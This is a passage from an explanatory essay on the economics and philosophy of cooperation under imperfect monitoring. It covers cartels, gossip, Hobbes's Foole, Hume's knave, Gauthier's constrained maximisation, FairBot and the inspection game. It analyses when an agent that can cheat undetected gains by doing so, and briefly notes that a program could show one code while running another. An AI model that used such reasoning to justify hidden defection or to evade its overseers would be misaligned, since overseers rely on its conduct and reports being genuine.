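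The threat also fails when both sides know which round is the last. If there are ten rounds, both cheat in round ten because there is no later cooperation to protect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they gain nothing by being honest then, and they cheat in that round too. The same reasoning applies back to round one. Perfect detection doesn't help, because the partners have no future cooperation to lose, and only an outside penalty could deter them.

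An uncertain ending avoids the problem. Cooperation can also survive a known ending if the players are unsure about each other. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if your partner might be someone who cooperates when you do, you can have a selfish reason to act the same way until close to the end.

### When honest people set off the alarm

The formula for q assumes that only partners who cheat risk losing the relationship. In practice, a parcel can go missing even though the seller posted it, and the buyer may not be able to tell this from fraud. Suppose a bad signal, such as a missing parcel, appears with probability a when both partners are honest and with probability b when one of them cheats. Suppose also that the partners stop cooperating for good after the first bad signal.

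Let V be the value of an honest relationship, counting the present round. It consists of 1 for this round plus, if no false alarm occurs, the discounted value of carrying on:

V = 1 + d(1 − a)V, so V = 1/(1 − d(1 − a))

Cheating once gains g and raises the chance of losing the relationship from a to b. Cheating does not pay if

d(b − a)V ≥ g

With d at 0.9 and a at 5%, V is about 6.9, compared with 10 without false alarms. If g is 1, b must exceed a by at least 16 percentage points, so cheating must produce a bad signal at least 21% of the time, up from 11% without false alarms.

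The gap matters, rather than b alone, for the same reason as in the breath tests: honesty only lowers the risk of punishment. In a relationship, false alarms also reduce V, which leaves less to lose. Putting the expression for V into the condition gives

b ≥ g(1 − d)/d + (1 + g)a

This is the old threshold plus (1 + g) times the false alarm rate. When g is 1, every percentage point of false alarms adds two points to the detection rate the partners need.

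| False alarms per honest round (a) | Value of an honest relationship (V) | Lowest b that deters (d = 0.9, g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 11% |
| 5% | 6.9 | 21% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 51% |
| 44% | 2.0 | 100% |

If more than about 44% of honest rounds set off the alarm, even a signal that exposes every cheat will not deter. Patience helps only up to a point. As d approaches 1, the condition becomes b ≥ (1 + g)a, so with g at 1, cheating must set off the alarm at least twice as often as honesty does, no matter how much the partners value the future. (When few people cheat, false alarms cause a further problem, because most of the people who set off the alarm may be innocent.)

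Partners with better evidence can be more forgiving. Suppose b is 50% and a is still 5%. If the partners break up after every bad signal, honest people average 0.69 a round over the long run, after discounting. But a 28% chance of breaking up after each bad signal is enough to deter cheating, and it raises the average to 0.89. So improving detection can spare honest people some punishment even when detection is already good enough to deter cheating.

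They can also collect evidence over several rounds before acting. The weak signal appears in 5% of honest rounds and 21% of dishonest ones. Over 20 rounds, an honest partner produces four or more bad signals only 1.6% of the time, while someone who cheats in every round does so about 63% of the time. But waiting weakens the punishment, because at a discount factor of 0.9 a loss 20 rounds away has only 12% of its full weight. Someone who cheats only once in 20 rounds is also hard to distinguish from an honest partner.

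*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for players who test each other's conduct statistically and stop cooperating once the evidence of cheating is strong enough. The paper compares this with how anti-doping authorities track an athlete's blood values and impose sanctions once it is sufficiently unlikely that the athlete is clean. One of its tests runs continuously and keeps the chance of ever punishing an honest player below a chosen limit, but its guarantees cover only players who cheat in the same way in every round. The other test, which examines fixed blocks of rounds, deters cheats who vary their behaviour but sets no overall limit on false punishments.

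### Price wars among honest firms

Firms that secretly agree to keep prices high have the same problem. Each promises to restrict its output but could make more money by selling a little extra. The others can't see how much it sells. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats but also when customers want less.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how such a cartel could last. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they start a price war, in which each firm increases production to the level it would choose if it cared only about current profits. After a fixed number of weeks they return to the agreement. A firm that secretly sells more makes a low price more likely, and so risks a price war that hurts it too. With the right trigger price and length of price war, the expected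 loss from this risk exactly cancels the gain from selling more.

So no firm ever cheats. Low demand causes every price war, and every firm knows this. The firms still have to carry out each price war, because if they excused low prices whenever they believed everyone was honest, cheating would become profitable again.

Green and Porter give an example in which each normal week has a 2.5% chance of setting off a ten-week price war. On average, the firms cooperate for 40 weeks and then fight for ten, so they have about one price war a year. None of the firms is cheating, so an investigator who took each price war as proof of cheating would be wrong about once a year. The figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, an industry that Green and Porter thought fitted the model well.

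In Green and Porter's model, such price wars keep the cartel going. Before then, economists had often seen them as a sign that a cartel was collapsing, and some concluded that the authorities had no need to step in. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed the evidence in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and found that the two kinds of price war are hard to tell apart in real industries. They conclude that cheating breaks up cartels only occasionally, and that new competitors and the need to renegotiate when conditions change are bigger threats. They trace many price wars to bargaining problems of this kind. The model may therefore explain some price wars, but not most.

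#### Punishing everyone or punishing the suspect

In 1986 Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed that the best scheme for a cartel that always treats its members alike needs only two modes, the best available equilibrium and the worst. The cartel should react harshly to the prices that are the strongest evidence of cheating, because a milder reaction to a wider range of prices would punish honest firms more often. They later extended the method to other repeated games. It treats each round as a single game in which the signal determines the payoffs each player can expect in future. The only condition is that an equilibrium can deliver those payoffs.

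Green and Porter's firms have to punish everyone because they cannot tell from a low price who caused it, and each price war destroys profits that nobody gets back. If the evidence pointed to a particular firm, the others could make that firm give up some of its share to them, and their total profits would stay the same.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) generalized this in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. If all players see the same signals, and a deviation by one player never produces the same pattern of signals as a deviation by another, sufficiently patient players can achieve almost anything they could have achieved with perfect monitoring. This holds even when the signals are very noisy.

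But "sufficiently patient" can mean very patient. Wolitzky (2022) points out in the survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the theorem holds even when the signals are almost useless, because patient players can attach very large future losses to very small differences in evidence. The weaker the evidence, the more patient they have to be. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) adds that players can sustain fewer outcomes if their arrangement can't be tailored to an exact discount factor, and that this restriction matters more as monitoring gets worse.

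### Cooperation among strangers

If everyone in a community could see everything, the patience needed to sustain cooperation would not depend on the community's size. But people in large groups see little of what the others do. They can often observe only a total, such as the pollution in a shared lake, which one person's behaviour hardly affects. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* shows that when what players observe barely depends on any one of them, they must behave in every round almost as if there were no future.

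People who deal in pairs at least see what their own partner does. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that this can be enough to sustain cooperation, even among strangers who never learn each other's names. Everyone starts out honest, but anyone who meets a cheat begins to cheat too. Cheating then spreads from partner to partner until the first cheat can find hardly any honest partners, even though nobody ever identified him.

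If the number of cheats doubled every round, cheating would reach a thousand people in about 10 rounds and a million in about 20. The patience needed to deter the first cheat therefore grows only slowly with the size of the community.

One difficulty is that someone who has just met a cheat may not want to pass the cheating on, because most other people are still honest and a patient person might prefer to keep cooperating with them for as long as possible. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) deals with this by making the punishment less severe. In one version, the whole community occasionally starts cooperating again, prompted by a random event that everyone can see. A mistake then doesn't destroy cooperation for good, and Ellison showed that the community loses little as long as mistakes are rare.

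Later work is less encouraging. Wolitzky describes a result he proved with Takuo Sugaya, in which each person has a small chance of being someone who always cheats, whatever the consequences. Cooperation then almost disappears in a large enough anonymous community, however patient the other people are. If each of 10,000 people has a 1% chance of being such a cheat, there will be about 100 of them, and one more barely changes how the others behave. A self-interested person therefore loses almost nothing by cheating too.

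Recognising each other helps people who meet the same partners often, because each can remember how the other behaved and punish cheating. If any two people rarely meet again, the result is as bad as under anonymity, unless people can pass on information about third parties.

#### What mistakes cost a community

Even with good records, a community suffers more from false alarms than a pair does. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) compares a fixed pair with a large population whose members change partners every round. Joint projects always fail if either partner cheats, but one in nine fails even when both are honest. Everyone can see how their partner's earlier projects turned out, but not why any failed.

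Perfect cooperation would give an average payoff of 1. If cheating gains 0.4, the best possible average is 0.95 for the pair and 0.81 for the community. If cheating gains 0.5, the pair can still get about 0.94, but the community can't cooperate at all at that gain or any higher one. In a community, one accident can ruin the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it, because an honest person refuses to cooperate with someone whose reputation is ruined, and the failed project then damages the honest person's record too.

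These figures rest on the assumption that two partners never stay in a bad arrangement when they could both do better by cooperating. Without this assumption, some communities could do as well as a pair. Letting people decline a deal without a mark on their record would raise the community's payoff from 0.81 to about 0.90. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are relatively better at supporting small favours than large deals, provided that cheating becomes relatively more tempting as the stakes rise.

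### Gossip and slander

Gossip is the obvious way to warn others about a cheat. According to Wolitzky, partners who tell each other what they think of everyone else can, in theory, sustain cooperation in very large communities. This depends on what they say being accurate.

Vanderschraaf tested gossip in computer simulations with about 1,750 players, who wandered around a grid and dealt with those they met. A player who cheated an honest partner gained 2 and the victim lost 2, while two honest partners gained 1 each. Honest players kept a blacklist, refused to deal with anyone on it and swapped lists with everyone they did deal with. In an earlier version by Richard Gaylord and Louis D'Andria, half the players cheated at every opportunity but told the truth about it. Word spread quickly, and the cheaters did far worse than the honest half.

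Vanderschraaf then tested slightly cleverer cheats, who cheated only a third of the time and blacklisted each victim. The partners they had treated well believed these blacklists and refused to deal with the victims. Because players swap lists only when they deal, those partners never heard the victims' side. Over 500 rounds, the cheats earned more on average than the honest players.

The result depends on how many cheats there are and how often they cheat. The table shows runs of 1,000 rounds each, and in every run the cheats slander their victims.

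| Share of cheats | How often they cheat | Who does better on average |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 of the time | Cheats at first, then honest players |
| 50% | 1/3 of the time | Cheats |
| 50% | 3/4 of the time | Cheats until about round 600, then honest players by a little |
| 75% | 1/3 of the time | Cheats; honest players lose on average |
| 90% | 3/4 of the time | Cheats |

Cheats don't always need slander to do better than honest players. When they made up 95% of the players, they came out ahead over 1,000 rounds even though they cheated every time and never lied. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that someone who breaks agreements can't count on others to accept him. In these simulations, his argument is good advice only where most people are honest or the cheats are careless.

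The simulations show that gossip can fail, but not how often it fails among real people. Vanderschraaf's honest players believe every name on every list, and nobody changes strategy. Real people may doubt an accusation or ask someone else. Experimental evidence on this is limited. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* notes that almost all models and experiments assume honest gossip, and many of the experiments give participants no reason to lie. An experiment that compared different motives for gossip found, in the words of the paper's title, that *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*.

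Online markets have had to deal with dishonest reports. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other. Wolitzky cites a study of ratings from 2006 and 2007 which found that sellers often rated buyers just after the buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. A buyer who received poor goods therefore had a reason not to report them. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings, probably because of such retaliation.

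A bad rating also hurts less if the seller can open a new account. Nobody can then end up worse off than a newcomer, so a community that can't trace people's past accounts has to treat all newcomers badly, including honest ones, to penalize cheating at all.

Communities can also appoint someone to judge complaints. Vanderschraaf describes a model of medieval trade fairs in which a merchant who felt cheated could pay a judge to hear the case. A merchant found guilty had to compensate the victim or lose the chance to trade at the fair. Other merchants refused to deal with anyone who ignored a ruling, so the judge did not need soldiers. Later work found that this arrangement can survive mistaken rulings if they are rare enough. But a judge who is often wrong or takes bribes can do more damage than a gossip, because everyone acts on the ruling.

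## Whether an agent who can hide still has reason to cooperate

Gossip, bad ratings and judges can restrain a cheat only if somebody can tell who cheated. Plato, Thomas Hobbes and David Hume each imagined a person who expects to escape punishment. These characters have different reasons for their confidence, so a good reply to one may not work against another.

### The ring, the Foole and the knave

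In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon challenges Socrates to show that justice is worth having for its own sake. He tells the story of a shepherd in Lydia who finds a ring that can make him invisible. The shepherd gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man with such a ring would behave no better, and that if he refused to use it to do wrong, people would privately think him an idiot.

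The ring reduces the chance that anyone notices the act to zero. Glaucon then describes a case without magic, in which a perfectly unjust man has the greatest reputation for justice. If one of his crimes comes to light, he can still use eloquence, force, money and friends to avoid punishment. Glaucon compares him with a just man whom everybody believes to be unjust, and asks which of the two is happier.

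In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates eventually replies that escaping detection does the wrongdoer no good. A wrongdoer who goes undetected becomes a still worse man, he argues, while punishment tames one who is caught. This reply counts the state of the soul as part of the payoff, so it gives no reason for honesty to an agent that cares about money and power but not about its soul.

Hobbes came close to stating the enforcement argument. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that nothing is just or unjust until some power can make people keep their agreements "by the terror of some punishment, greater than the benefit they expect". But he left out the probability of punishment, and a punishment slightly greater than the benefit deters a self-interested agent only if it is almost certain.

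Hobbes then introduces a character called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he benefits from doing so. His strongest case is a gain so large that whoever gets it can ignore other people's reproaches and power, such as a kingdom won by treachery. The Foole doesn't need secrecy here, because nobody can punish the winner even if everyone knows what he did.

Hume's "sensible knave", from the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), is less ambitious. He accepts that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but takes advantage of the exceptions. He assumes that some dishonest acts will add a good deal to his fortune without seriously damaging his society. He can profit even when the average probability of detection is high, because he chooses occasions when it is low, like the passengers in Brussels who check where the inspectors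 are before they board.

### What Hobbes and Hume replied

Hobbes considers only cases where the other party has already kept their side of the agreement, or where some power will make them keep it, so the Foole can't justify breaking it as self-defence. Hobbes argues that an act likely to end in ruin is unreasonable even if it turns out well by luck. Breaking agreements is such an act, because nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and allies will accept a known promise-breaker only by mistake. He can't count on them to make that mistake. Hobbes gives a similar answer about seizing a kingdom. The rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed, and if he succeeds, he teaches others to do the same to him.

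In terms of the threshold formula, Hobbes argues that the loss L is enormous. If losing all one's allies is a thousand times as large a loss as the gain from one broken promise, the threshold probability is about 0.1%, and Hobbes is right about any breach with a higher risk of discovery. But no finite loss brings the threshold to zero. The philosopher Gregory Kavka objected that a breach is reasonable if the chance of discovery is small enough and the gain large enough. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, calls this the most compelling objection to Hobbes's reply.

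Hobbes also makes his task easier by answering a Foole who "declares" that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Anyone who announces this will soon have few helpers. Kinch Hoekstra thinks Hobbes mainly had this outspoken Foole in mind, but Peter Hayes replied that the only Foole worth arguing against is one who keeps quiet.

Hume admits that he can hardly convince someone who finds the knave's reasoning persuasive. A man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost a considerable motive to be honest. For everyone else, Hume's reasons to be honest are peace of mind and the pleasure of looking back on one's own conduct. He thinks even successful knaves are dupes, because they have given up these satisfactions for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

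Only one of Hume's replies concerns detection. He writes that knaves mean to cheat secretly and in moderation, but sooner or later an opportunity tempts them too far and they lose their reputation for good. This may well be true of many people who live by small frauds, but it depends on a human weakness that an agent that always picks the highest expected payoff doesn't have.

### A Foole with a ring

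In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) gives Hobbes's Foole the shepherd's ring, which in this version can also make its wearer look like somebody else. The Invisible Foole can make an agreement under another person's face, take what the other side owes him and vanish when it's his turn to do his part. He wants only things like money and other people's labour, so Socrates' warning about his soul doesn't move him. Vanderschraaf notes that real people can get some of the same power from a mask on a dark street or a stolen credit card number.

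Vanderschraaf offers two replies. Both are set in a community where, as in the last section, members change partners and can cooperate or cheat in each round. Members normally follow a forgiving rule that Robert Sugden studied in the 1980s. They cooperate with innocent partners and cheat guilty ones, and a guilty person becomes innocent again by cooperating once. This rule doesn't restrain the Invisible Foole, because the community punishes the person he impersonated.

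#### If the ring may fail

One reply is that the ring could get lost or stop working. Suppose everyone follows the forgiving rule, except that they never again cooperate with anyone they know to have cheated with a ring. Vanderschraaf reports that if the community's chance of discovering these cheaters in each round and the members' discount factors are high enough, this pattern is an equilibrium, and the Invisible Foole does better by being honest.

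The payoffs in the last section give a rough idea of how high q must be. Someone who cheats with the ring in every round until the community finds out can expect a total of (1 + g)/(1 − d(1 − q)), where g is the extra gain from cheating in a round and d is the discount factor. An honest person gets 1/(1 − d). The threshold for q is therefore the same as for a cheat without a ring. If cheating doubles the payoff of a round and d is 0.9, the threshold is 11%, so concealment must fail within about nine rounds on average. If concealment lasts 50 rounds on average, q is 2%, and with the same gain from cheating, only someone with a discount factor of about 0.98 or more has reason to be honest.

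In this simple version, the threat deters only someone who has not yet cheated. Someone who has cheated with the ring once will lose everything if the community finds out, whether or not he does it again. If further offences don't make discovery more likely, he may as well cheat in every round. Like the kidnapper in the discussion of marginal deterrence, he already faces the heaviest penalty, so the threat gives him no reason to stop.

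#### If the ring never fails

If the ring always works, the community can never punish its owner directly, but his victims may stop trusting anyone. In Vanderschraaf's other strategy, people follow the forgiving rule, but each time somebody cheats them, there is some chance that they cheat everyone from then on. Distrust then spreads as it does among Kandori's strangers, and the hidden cheat runs out of people to exploit. Vanderschraaf reports that everyone following this strategy is also an equilibrium if people care enough about future payoffs.

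Agents who can hide may have to be very patient for this threat to restrain them. Suppose a victim responds to being cheated by starting to cheat everybody one time in ten. Each such cheat then creates about one more every ten rounds, so their number grows by at most about 10% a round and takes at least 72 rounds to go from one to a thousand. At a discount factor of 0.9, a loss 72 rounds away has only about 0.05% of its full weight. In a large community, the threat will restrain a hidden cheat only if he cares a great deal about the distant future or if victims start cheating much more readily.

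Such neighbours are also a danger to one another, because people sometimes break agreements by accident, and each accident could permanently turn an honest person into a cheat. Vanderschraaf makes a similar point about communities that never forgive, where eventually everyone is guilty of something and nobody cooperates.

Vanderschraaf judges both replies inconclusive. They show that the Invisible Foole can have good reason to be honest, provided the people around him really are that unforgiving. But the Foole has no reason to assume this in advance. Vanderschraaf mentions the Melians' warning to the Athenians that Athens might one day be helpless itself and suffer for its injustice. He accepts that such examples are weak evidence of how a community would treat people with rings.

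He finds Hobbes's reply to the ordinary Foole inconclusive for much the same reasons. Repeated dealings allow many equilibria, as the folk theorem shows, and the Foole may not know which one he is in. If everyone around him always keeps their word, they may be ready to punish a cheat, or they may cooperate whatever he does. In the second case, a self-interested newcomer does best to cheat them all. Even people willing to punish need to know who cheated, which may take institutions such as credit bureaus.

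### Fifty small risks

Hidden wrongdoing also becomes risky when repeated because, as Stigler pointed out about frequent offenders, small risks add up. If each act independently has a 5% chance of exposure, the chance of being exposed at least once is just over 50% after 14 acts and about 92% after 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Socrates makes a similar point near the end of Plato's *The Republic*. He compares clever unjust people to runners who start fast but do badly on the way back, and says that most of them are caught in the end, even if they escape when young.

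A 92% chance of eventual exposure may do little to deter a self-interested agent. Suppose that each act carries a 5% risk of exposure, that each success gains the agent G, and that exposure means losing L and ends the cheating. Someone who plans 50 acts can expect about 17.5 successes and has a 92% chance of losing L, so the plan breaks even when L is 19 times G. A single act breaks even at the same point. If one act is worth the risk, the whole series is too, even though it will probably end in exposure.

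Accumulating risk therefore adds a reason to cooperate only under further conditions. One is that exposure also reveals earlier acts, so the penalty grows with their number. Another is that the cheat has underestimated how quickly small risks add up, which is a common mistake but not one a careful agent would make.

The risks may also add up more slowly. If practice reduces the risk by a tenth after each act, the total chance of exposure never rises above about 40%, however many acts follow. Acts that use the same method may not be independent, because a forged document that fools an auditor once may fool him every time.

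The argument doesn't apply to an agent who needs only one act, because the risk stays at 5%. The shepherd who becomes king and the Foole who wins a kingdom by treachery are both in this position. Hume's knave cheats whenever a good occasion arises, so he has more reason to worry about the total risk.

### Guilt and suspicion

Robson argues that the most important Foole to answer is one who hides his policy of breaking agreements when he gains by it, and who will have to live with the results for years. An openly dishonest person is easier to refute. Someone with three months to live may be acting sensibly if he cheats on a contract, undetected, to pay for something that matters to him.

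Robson's main argument is that the covert Foole risks severe guilt early on or exposure later. The first few betrayals cause the most guilt, and although each later one adds less, the total keeps growing. Some people eventually become numb to it. But guilt was also what held them back, so they now break more agreements and are more likely to be found out.

A rational person with a strong conscience will never commit a first betrayal if the guilt would outweigh anything they could gain from it. Later betrayals may cause little enough guilt to be worthwhile, but only for someone who has already made the mistake of committing the first.

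Guilt is unpleasant, so even a self-interested agent that expects to feel guilty will count that against breaking a rule, whether or not it values the rule. This argument doesn't apply to someone who feels no guilt and knows it. Robson accepts that his argument covers many Fooles but perhaps not all, and that practice may make some of them harder to catch. He adds that nobody can know in advance how bad they will feel afterwards. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but a large enough gain could still justify the risk.

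Robson's other argument is that someone who finds it easy to deceive his friends has evidence that they could just as easily be deceiving him. The more often he succeeds, the less he can trust anyone, and Robson thinks this could make his everyday life unbearable. This argument doesn't depend on the deceiver feeling guilty or being caught.

Robson also considers a person whose neighbours are about as willing to break agreements as he is. If he keeps his word, that is evidence that they will keep theirs. Some decision theorists think people should choose the act that gives them the best evidence of a good outcome, and on that view he has a reason to keep his word even if nobody would find out that he had broken it. Others think only the effects of an act matter. On their view he has no such reason, because a secret betrayal can't cause his neighbours to betray him.

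### Judging the agent instead of the act

The replies so far try to show that dishonest acts are not worth the risk. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues instead that someone who can hide his actions may still be unable to hide his character, so other people can refuse to deal with him before he has done anything wrong.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser decides each time whether it would gain by cheating, like the self-interested agent in the enforcement argument. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by cheating them, and doesn't cooperate with anyone else.

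According to Zenzinger's *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Gauthier was dissatisfied with Hobbes's reply because a person who keeps promises only for fear of losing his allies is still a straightforward maximiser, though one who looks further ahead. Gauthier also thought that relying on a sovereign to enforce agreements was wasteful, because people who could keep them without one would save the cost of maintaining it.

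Suppose everyone could see everyone else's disposition. If Bill and Rose, the owners of the two caps, were both constrained maximisers, they would swap and get 3 each. In any other pairing, both would keep their caps and get 1 each. Nobody could get the 4 that comes from cheating an honest partner. A self-interested person who could choose a disposition would therefore do best to become a constrained maximiser.

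#### How well people must judge each other

People aren't transparent in this way, but Gauthier thought they were at least translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty. To work out how accurate these judgements must be, we can set the payoff for cheating an honest partner at 1 and the payoff for being cheated at 0. Let u be the payoff when neither partner cooperates and v the payoff when both do.

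Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability s. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it wrongly trusts the other and is cheated with probability e. In all other cases, both partners get u.

A constrained maximiser gains v − u from each success and loses u each time someone cheats it. Its average payoff is

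u + rs(v − u) − (1 − r)eu

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u each time it manages to cheat someone, so its average payoff is

u + re(1 − u)

Setting the first above the second and rearranging gives Gauthier's condition for constraint to pay:

s/e > (1 − u)/(v − u) + [(1 − r)/r] × u/(v − u)

In Gauthier's example, u is 1/3, v is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers, so s must be more than three times e for them to do better than straightforward maximisers. Suppose constrained maximisers cooperate in two thirds of their meetings with each other (s) and are exploited in a fifth of their meetings with straightforward maximisers (e). The ratio of s to e is then 3.33, and constrained maximisers average 0.411 against 0.400 for straightforward maximisers. If e rises to a quarter, the ratio falls to 2.67, and constrained maximisers average 0.403 against 0.417.

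The required ratio depends heavily on how many others are constrained maximisers. The table uses the same payoffs, with s assumed to be two thirds.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | Ratio s/e must exceed | Constraint pays if e is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6% |
| 25% | 5 | 13% |
| 50% | 3 | 22% |
| 75% | 2.3 | 29% |
| 95% | 2.1 | 32% |

Where most people cheat, a constrained maximiser has few chances to cooperate and many to be exploited, so they benefit from being willing to cooperate only if they almost never misjudge anyone. Gauthier's argument is therefore much stronger for someone who already lives among cooperative people.

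Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, which can happen when one constrained maximiser trusts another who doesn't recognise it as one. But Franssen still finds the argument defective as an account of strategic choice. It arguably works only for a single rational newcomer among people who follow simple rules, not for a population in which everyone chooses a disposition rationally.

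### Passing for honest

An agent who can seem constrained without being so gains most by doing that. Glaucon had already said that the height of injustice is to be thought just when one isn't. Suppose that in Gauthier's example one straightforward maximiser could win trust as often as the constrained maximisers win each other's, two thirds of the time. He would average 0.556, while they would average 0.411. If every straightforward maximiser could do this, s and e would be equal, and constraint would not be advantageous in any population.

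Gauthier's argument fails if cheats can easily and reliably pass as constrained maximisers. He answered that constrained maximisers must be good at detecting other people's dispositions, since otherwise they gain little from their constraint. But cheats have just as much reason to improve their disguise, and decision theory can't determine which side will do better. In *Morality and rationality*, Browne (2005) concludes that Gauthier fails to show that constraint benefits an agent more than the selective cheating of Hobbes's Foole and Hume's knave. In her view, Hobbes and Hume fail to answer them too.

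Gauthier also has to explain why a constrained maximiser would not change its mind. Suppose Bill correctly sees that Rose is constrained, and hands over his cap first. She would still prefer to have both caps. If she can now drop her disposition, she will, so Bill was wrong to trust her. Zenzinger, who credits the point to the philosopher Richmond Campbell, concludes that dispositions must be permanent for Gauthier's argument to work. Gauthier never explicitly argued for permanence, so Zenzinger suggests how he might have. If constraint is worth choosing, and benefits only those who can't abandon it, then it is rational to give up the ability to abandon it.

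It is doubtful that people can do this at will. In a puzzle Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon, which would make you painfully ill for a day. You get the money for the intention alone, and you get it before the time comes to drink, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin. Since you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

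### Feelings that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can make it harder for people to abandon a commitment to cooperate, and harder for cheats to fake one. People can't stop feeling guilty just because guilt loses them money, and they show their feelings in ways that are hard to control, such as blushing or a change in the voice. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a partner is more reliable than someone who would only calculate, and others may be able to see the difference. The person prone to guilt loses money whenever she passes up a safe chance to cheat. But people choose her for ventures in which they could never catch a cheat, and she can earn more from these than she gives up.

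Frank also thought that people who rely on calculation alone are poor at imitating honesty. The gain from cheating usually comes at once and the punishment later, and people tend to give too much weight to what comes first. Even someone who means to cheat only when it is safe will therefore sometimes take a bad risk. This offers a psychological explanation for Hume's claim that knaves eventually give in to temptation. Guilt can counteract the temptation because it is also felt immediately.

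Frank didn't expect everyone to become honest. In one of his examples, partners get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 6 and the honest partner gets nothing. An honest person can give up 1 to study people closely enough to find an honest partner, which leaves her with 3. If she picks a partner at random, she gets on average 4 multiplied by the share of honest people.

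When fewer than 75% of people are honest, an honest person benefits from looking closely at potential partners. Cheats can then deal only with each other and get 2, so honest people do better and their share grows. When more than 75% are honest, looking closely isn't worth the effort, so honest people stop, and cheats get 2 more than honest people on average. The population therefore settles at about 75% honest. Some cheats survive because enough people are honest that checking isn't worthwhile.

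In an experiment published in 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before they played a single prisoner's dilemma with each other. The players' predictions of who would cheat were more accurate than chance. This supports the idea that people are translucent, but it does not show that they are translucent enough for Gauthier's argument. With the payoffs above, that argument requires s to be more than twice e even where nearly everyone is honest. The experiment also does not show how well the players would have predicted cheating by practised liars.

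### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can be more transparent than people, because one program can read another's code before deciding what to do. The simplest way to use this is for a program to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. But two programs that behave identically would then fail to cooperate if their code differed by even a single character.

Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues described a more flexible program, FairBot, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014). FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it cheats. No opponent can exploit it as long as its method of proof never proves anything false.

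Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a suitable formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

If the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can establish this from FairBot's code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement itself, so the two programs find the proof and cooperate. They don't have to be exact copies, because the proof depends on what the programs do and not on how they are written.

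FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could gain by cheating. The same paper describes PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but cheats programs that always cooperate, as the Foole would cheat neighbours who never punish anyone. Being able to prove how others will behave can make cooperation safe between careful agents, but it doesn't protect those who cooperate with everyone.

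These results require each program to see the code its opponent will actually run and to have enough computing power to find the proof. People can't inspect each other this way, and whether they can read an AI system's dispositions is a separate question. Even a program can still mimic FairBot if it can display FairBot's code while running something else.

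## Why inspectors may look less when penalties rise

FairBot decides what to do by working out what its opponent will do. Inspectors and the people they inspect also have to anticipate each other, but most of the calculations so far have ignored this. The Vienna fare calculation, for example, assumed that the chance of being caught stayed the same however many passengers dodged. But inspections cost money, and an inspector who expects everyone to have a ticket has little reason to board the tram.

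### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, in which a citizen chooses whether to break a rule and an inspector chooses, at the same time, whether to inspect. The citizen gains g by breaking the rule but pays a penalty F, which is larger than g, if the inspector inspects. An inspection costs the inspector k and uncovers any violation, which earns the inspector a reward r, which is larger than k. The table gives the payoffs when g is 5, F is 20, k is 2 and r is 10, with the citizen's payoff first.

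| | Inspector looks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizen violates** | −15, 8 | 5, 0 |
| **Citizen complies** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the citizen is sure to comply, the inspector saves 2 by staying away. But if the inspector is sure to stay away, the citizen gains 5 by violating. The inspector should then inspect, so the citizen should comply, and the reasoning starts again. Full compliance can't last between two self-interested players, because it leaves the inspector no reason to inspect.

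The only equilibrium is one in which both sides are unpredictable. Let y be the probability of an inspection and x the probability of a violation. Violating pays g − yF on average and complying pays nothing, so the citizen is indifferent when

y = g/F

Inspecting pays xr − k on average and staying away pays nothing, so the inspector is indifferent when

x = k/r

With these numbers, the inspector looks 25% of the time and the citizen violates 20% of the time. Nobody has to choose at random, since the result is the same in a large population where one citizen in five violates and the inspectors check one in four.

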